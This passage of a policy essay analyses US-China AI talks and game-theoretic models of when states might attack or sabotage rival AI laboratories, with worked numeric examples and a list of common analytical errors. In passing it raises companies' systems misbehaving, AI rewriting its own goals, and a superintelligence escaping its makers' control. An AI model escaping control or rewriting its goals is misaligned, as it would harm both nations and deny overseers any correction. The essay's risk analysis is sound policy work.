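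The new talks began in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Trump and Xi then announced the incident channel and the regular dialogue that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify its use, or what information each side would share.

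Both governments seemed to want to settle these details in November. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, outlined an agenda in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after talking to someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. Under that agenda, the two countries would define what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent instead expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command.

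The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Since October, officials had been discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The only specific result anyone has described is an understanding, reported by Bessent, that humans must take part in major military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the overall operation.

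It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming three days before. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have published any result. The two sides may have met quietly, or postponed the meeting after the new American chip controls of 16 November, but it is too early to count the second round as an achievement.

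| Announcement | Published by both governments? | Specific duty? | Means of checking it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Yes | Yes, but narrow | None |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Not yet, because "incident" has no agreed meaning | None |
| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | To meet again by November | Public, but unconfirmed |
| Humans in major military decisions (November 2026) | No, only Bessent's account | Unclear | None |

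None of these is a treaty, and none limits how fast either country may develop AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Both judgements seem right for 2026, though a serious accident could quickly change the situation. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

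### Calls to slow down

Pressure for stricter limits has come mostly from outside the two governments. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

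Amodei and Altman have since said that their companies slowed internal development, and Altman said this meant losing real ground to competitors. A Chinese analyst might find this more convincing than a speech, because a company bent on winning would not want to lose ground. But outsiders cannot easily confirm the slowdown, and the companies can reverse it at any time. They may also have slowed down because their systems were misbehaving, which is little evidence of what the American government would do with a lead.

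VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Prominent Chinese experts also reject a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. These experts are advisers, not China's leadership, but a country that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to distrust a country that is ahead and suggests that everyone slow down.

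The two sides are closer on the narrower question of restricting AI that modifies or improves itself. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wants mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident. Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. This limit would not affect ordinary commercial AI, but it would slow the process most likely to turn a lead of months into a lasting one. Compliance would be very hard to check, because inspectors would need to see how a laboratory uses its chips.

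## Combining the factors into one judgement

As long as nobody can verify compliance with a limit on self-improving AI, each government has to decide for itself how dangerous its rival's progress is and whether to respond. It has to weigh the factors together. A government that is certain its rival will overtake it might still not attack if no attack would work, and a government with an easy target might have no reason to attack.

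### Burdette and Demelash's framework

Burdette and Demelash made the most direct attempt to combine the factors. Their framework has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how effective preventive attacks would be, the costs of those attacks, and how far leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here includes war and any excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

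Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios for how such pressure could lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to keep an AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one.

Before attacking to stop a rival's AGI, leaders would have to believe that it would put them at the mercy of an enemy, that force could prevent this, and that the attack would not escalate into a general war that did just as much harm. If they had a 30 per cent chance of holding each belief, independently of the others, they would hold all three less than 3 per cent of the time. The true figure could be considerably higher, because real beliefs are not independent and a frightened government may talk itself into all three together.

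Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that the United States or China would start a war over AI. They expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it is only a theoretical possibility, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

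Even if war is unlikely, an attack may not be. In their working paper, Burdette and Demelash wrote that "preventive war" was more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. In the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they changed the term to "preventive attacks" and kept "war" for the outcome they consider improbable. A reader told only that war is unlikely could wrongly conclude that laboratories are safe from sabotage.

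The conclusion about monopolies is surprising, because the state that is behind has more to fear. But that state has to act on a forecast, against a rival at least as advanced as itself. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it is surer of what it would lose. Its attack is also more likely to work and may do it less harm, because it may be able to use AGI to find targets and weaken retaliation.

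There are also reasons to doubt this conclusion. A state that loses its monopoly returns to rough equality, which is much less frightening than being dominated. It might keep its lead by continuing to improve its AI, or get what it wants through threats. And if Fearon is right that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, attacking a nuclear-armed follower would still risk devastating retaliation.

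The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. The United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and American intelligence thought 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. This case suggests that a monopoly alone gives too little reason to attack, but it does not refute Burdette and Demelash, because an AGI monopolist might have better weapons and better warning.

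Their comparison also leaves open which kind of attack is more likely overall. Suppose one state has a 20 per cent chance of getting an AGI monopoly and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of attacking to keep it. The overall chance of such an attack is 1 per cent. If there is also an 80 per cent chance that some government comes to fear a rival's monopoly, and a 2 per cent chance that it then attacks, the overall chance of that attack is 1.6 per cent. A monopolist is more than twice as likely to attack as a frightened follower, but an attack by the follower is more likely overall because the fear is four times as likely to arise as the monopoly.

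### A race in which nobody can attack

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when the race to AGI has this structure.

Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one will reach AGI first and receive A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI, and instability between great powers.

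If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, a country can expect the following:

| | Its rival keeps the baseline pace | Its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps the baseline pace** | 70 | 58 − c |
| **It accelerates** | 82 − c | 70 − c |

*Calculated from the model of Abraham and colleagues with invented values.*

If c is 5, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, because it brings 77 instead of 70, or 65 instead of 53. Both countries therefore accelerate and end up with 65 each, when they could have had 70. If c is 20, a country whose rival holds back does best to hold back too, since accelerating would bring only 62. But it should still accelerate if it expects its rival to, because it will pay the shared cost anyway and would otherwise also fall behind. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

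(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side, which is 12 here, is what a country gains in expected payoff by racing ahead of a slower rival. When c is larger than this, restraint can last if each country trusts the other enough. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 12/c. This threshold falls as both countries' fear of an accident grows, from 60 per cent when c is 20 to 30 per cent when c is 40.

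This result relies on the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger and a second adds none. If a second would add more than 12 to the cost, a country should hold back even while its rival races. Abraham and colleagues also assume that AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries are alike, and that both see the same risks and benefits. None of these assumptions fits the United States and China very well. For example, if China expects to gain mainly by adopting AI quickly, its B may be nearly as large as its A, and it has little reason to race.

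The countries in this game also have no way to attack each other. War is included only as part of c, a fixed penalty for going too fast. The game can explain why two governments that dislike the race still take part in it, but it can't explain when one would rather bomb the other's laboratories.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Suppose c is 5, and in each round before AGI arrives, mutual restraint earns each country 1 more than mutual racing, while a country that cheats alone earns 2 more.

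| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 14.0 | Yes |
| 30% | 5.0 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.0 | No |
| 80% | 10.0 | 5.3 | No |

*Calculated from the same model with invented values.*

As AGI gets closer, cheating is more likely to win the race outright, and there is less time left to punish it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state can't prove its restraint to others unless it can see what its own companies are doing. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that wants above all to be first will stop only if it expects to get caught.

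The RAND researchers recommend setting up arrangements, while there is still time to enforce them, that link a country's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand. This makes sense if the winner still needs other countries afterwards. But a state with a decisive advantage could ignore such an arrangement, so the commitment problem would remain.

### When sabotage is the best reply

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In his simplest game, the two economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation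 and AI that does not do what its makers intend.

A small example, with numbers that are not Root's, shows how shared dangers can reverse the result. The table gives one country's payoff.

| | Its rival cooperates | Its rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 10 | 2 |
| **It sabotages** | 12 | 4 |

Sabotage is better by 2 in both columns, so both countries choose it and each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would get if both cooperated. Now suppose that each country's sabotage also lowers both countries' payoffs by 3, because damaged laboratories skip safety work to catch up. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 9, compared with 10 for cooperating, and sabotaging a hostile one yields −2, compared with −1, so cooperation is better in both columns. If each country's sabotage lowered both payoffs by only 1, sabotage would still be the better choice.

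Shared fear of AI leads to cooperation only between governments that also think sabotage makes the danger worse. A government that believes its rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence may see sabotage as its safest option. If sabotage reduced the danger to both sides by 3, attacking a cooperative rival would bring 15. Proponents of MAIM rely on this motive when they argue that states will disable a reckless project.

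Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support restraint, but Root's repeated game has a different result. Both effects are plausible, since repetition lets a victim punish a cheat later but can also let a small early lead grow until punishment no longer matters. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether AI progress speeds itself up.

### What happens when people play

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested in a laboratory whether people behave as these theories predict. One player, the rising power, made an offer that the other, the declining power, could accept or answer by fighting. The rising power's chance of winning then increased, and the two bargained again. Participants fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, when the players could communicate, and when they dealt with each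 other repeatedly.

High fighting costs almost eliminated these wars, but only when the rising side's first offer was large enough. This fits the difference between Powell's and Fearon's thresholds, since the cost of war is much better at preventing war when the rising state does not exploit that cost. Laboratory participants do not face the losses of a real war, so the experiment supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

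RAND has begun to study the problem with Breakwater, a game about AI introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The researchers mainly want to know when competitors would use cyberattacks, military force or other hostile means to slow each other down. They also want to know how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable as it develops.

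RAND describes its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They are not yet enough to estimate how often governments would attack. If preventive attacks happened in 5 per cent of plays, there would be a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 20, and it would take 59 plays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A game about preventive attacks may also lead players to consider attacking when they otherwise wouldn't. The game will be most informative for comparing groups, such as teams who expect AGI in two years and similar teams who expect it in ten.

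### A worked example

The four variables of Burdette and Demelash fit roughly into one inequality. An attack pays if

q · h · s · V > C

where q is the chance that the feared shift in power comes, h is the chance that the rival would abuse its new strength, and s is the chance that the attack would avert the shift. V is the loss feared, and C is the attack's expected cost, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war. All the numbers in this example are invented, and V is always 100.

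| Situation | q | h | s | Expected loss averted | C | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that is behind considers an open strike | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9 | 20 | No |
| The same state gets better targeting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 21 | 20 | Yes |
| A monopolist faces a weak follower | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 28.8 | 20 | Yes |
| The follower accepts verified restraint | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 20 | No |
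| The state that is behind considers covert sabotage | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

In the first case, the government faces an alarming 30 per cent chance of losing 100, but a strike would probably fail and would save only 9 on average. Better targeting raises this to 21 and makes the attack worthwhile, although the rival has done nothing new. The margin is so small that the attack would no longer be worthwhile if the government lowered its estimate of h from 0.6 to 0.57.

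The monopolist's case supports Burdette and Demelash only under certain conditions. The monopolist gains by attacking because the follower is weak, which keeps C at 20. If the follower were China and the strike had a 30 per cent chance of starting a war with a loss of 100, C would be at least 30 and the monopolist would not gain by attacking. Nor would it gain if it valued its monopoly at 60, because the attack would then avert an expected loss of only 17.3.

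Verified restraint works here by making it unlikely that the follower will catch up. It does not have to be perfect, because the monopolist loses its reason for an open strike once q falls below 56 per cent. But if the monopolist could also carry out covert sabotage with an s of 0.1 and a C of 2, q would have to fall below 33 per cent to remove that temptation. An agreement that lowers q to between 33 and 56 per cent can therefore prevent a war without preventing sabotage.

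In the last case, sabotage is worthwhile even though it fails nine times out of ten, because attempting it involves so little loss. This depends on the conflict staying limited. Raising the chance of a war with a loss of 100 by one percentage point would wipe out the gain. A government that considers sabotage safe is therefore making a very precise claim about the risk of escalation, which it probably cannot support.

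The next table gives the chance of success that would justify an open strike at a cost of 20.

| | h = 0.3 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.3** | Never | Never | 74% |
| **q = 0.5** | Never | 67% | 44% |
| **q = 0.8** | 83% | 42% | 28% |

Most cases in the upper left of the table are safe no matter how good the attacker's weapons are. In the lower right, a government might launch a strike even though it would probably fail.

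### How the factors interact

The inequality treats its numbers as independent, but a change in one usually changes others. A failed attack, for example, can make the rival more hostile. Suppose failure would raise h from 0.6 to 0.9. In the second case, where the strike has a 30 per cent chance of failing, this raises the expected cost C by 4.5 to 24.5, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

The inequality also leaves out the value of waiting. In the second case, the government gains only 1 by attacking now. Suppose that in six months it will know for certain whether the shift is coming, but s will have fallen from 0.7 to 0.6. There is an even chance that the shift is coming, in which case a strike would avert an expected loss of 36 and cause a loss of 20, for a net gain of 16. Otherwise, the government can stay at peace. Waiting is therefore worth 8 on average, much more than attacking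 now.

But uncertainty gives a government reason to wait only while it expects that it could still strike effectively later. If the rival is moving its data centres underground and s will fall to 0.3, a later strike would avert only 18 even if the shift were certain. The government would then gain nothing by waiting and would have a small reason to attack at once.

Because of the transparency-security trade-off, inspections that lower q can also raise s. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while s rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected loss averted nearly doubles, from 9 to 16.8. An inspection that reveals a good target has to lower q a lot to offset the rise in s.

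Once a war has started for another reason, attacking laboratories adds less to the attacker's losses. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. In such a war, both countries would already be suffering most of the losses that normally deter an attack. If hitting data centres added only 5 to the attacker's losses, even the strike in the first case of the example, which averts a loss of 9, would be worthwhile. Avoiding wars over other issues may therefore be the most useful thing governments could do to prevent a preventive attack on AI.

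A rival's good intentions do not remove the risk that it will lose control of its AI. Delaney notes that an American superintelligence that escaped control could be as bad for China as one that the United States used to dominate it. Suppose Beijing sees only a 20 per cent chance that Washington would abuse its lead, but a 30 per cent chance that a well-meaning Washington would lose control of the AI. The total chance of disaster once the shift comes is then 44 per cent. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.7, including the risk of lost control raises the expected loss averted from 7 to 15.4. To reassure China, the United States would have to show both that it means well and that it can keep its AI under control.

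Beliefs about AGI affect both q and V, which makes it hard to advise governments. Clark asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI could become or to say little and hope for stability. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem with complacency, which makes leaders less likely to start a preventive war but also makes them neglect the danger of uncontrolled AI.

Leaders can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without believing that the first country to build it will dominate the others. Advisers can therefore explain both the risk of losing control and Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage. This is better than staying silent, because it can encourage caution without giving leaders a reason to attack.

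### Common errors

Analysts who make such judgements are likely to go wrong in several ways.

1. They add up warning signs when they should multiply chances. A hostile rival with giant data centres and a breakthrough in sight seems to offer three reasons to attack. If no attack could delay it, these reasons are together worth nothing.

2. They count national survival only once. A leader who says that a rival's AGI would mean the end of the country makes V enormous, and almost any attack then seems to pay. But a nuclear war could also end the country, so C has to grow as well.

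3. They read a small annual risk as a small risk. If the chance of a preventive attack is 1 per cent a year, it comes to 14 per cent over 15 years. Anyone who calls an attack unlikely should say over what period.

4. They mistake talk at home for evidence about the rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for lighter regulation and military contracts since about 2018. The day after he attended President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to "Win the AI War". He was then running Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Less than two months later he co-wrote the paper on MAIM, which warned against bids for dominance. The companies may sincerely fear China, but their advertisements are no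 evidence of what Beijing is planning.

5. They trust an assessment because a machine produced it. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* relays an analysis in The National Interest of an incident on 26 September 2026. An intelligence report prepared with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces got ready to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the claim was false. This is a second-hand account of a secret matter and may be wrong in its details, but the error it describes is an ordinary one. In the worked example, a false report that raised q from 0.5 to 0.8 would almost be enough to justify a strike with an s of 0.4.

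6. They treat what they cannot imagine as impossible. Rendall and colleagues make this criticism of Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. They are right that a threat can be hard to picture and still be likely. The opposite mistake is to give AGI every power that nobody has ruled out, which pushes q towards 1 without any evidence.

7. They forget that the rival is doing the same calculation. A state that believes its enemy is close to attacking may strike first or hide its laboratories, and the enemy will take either as proof of hostility. In the RAND interview about AGI Rideout, Frelinger describes fears about AGI as partly self-induced, because countries are reacting to expectations about a technology that does not yet exist.

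8. They report one answer where the evidence allows several. If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, h between 0.5 and 0.7, and s between 0.5 and 0.8, the expected loss averted could be anything from 10 to 33.6. With a cost of 20, the correct advice is that the attack may or may not pay, together with a list of the facts that would settle it. An official who asked for a yes or no will find this unsatisfying, but a confident answer would be a guess about whether to start a war.
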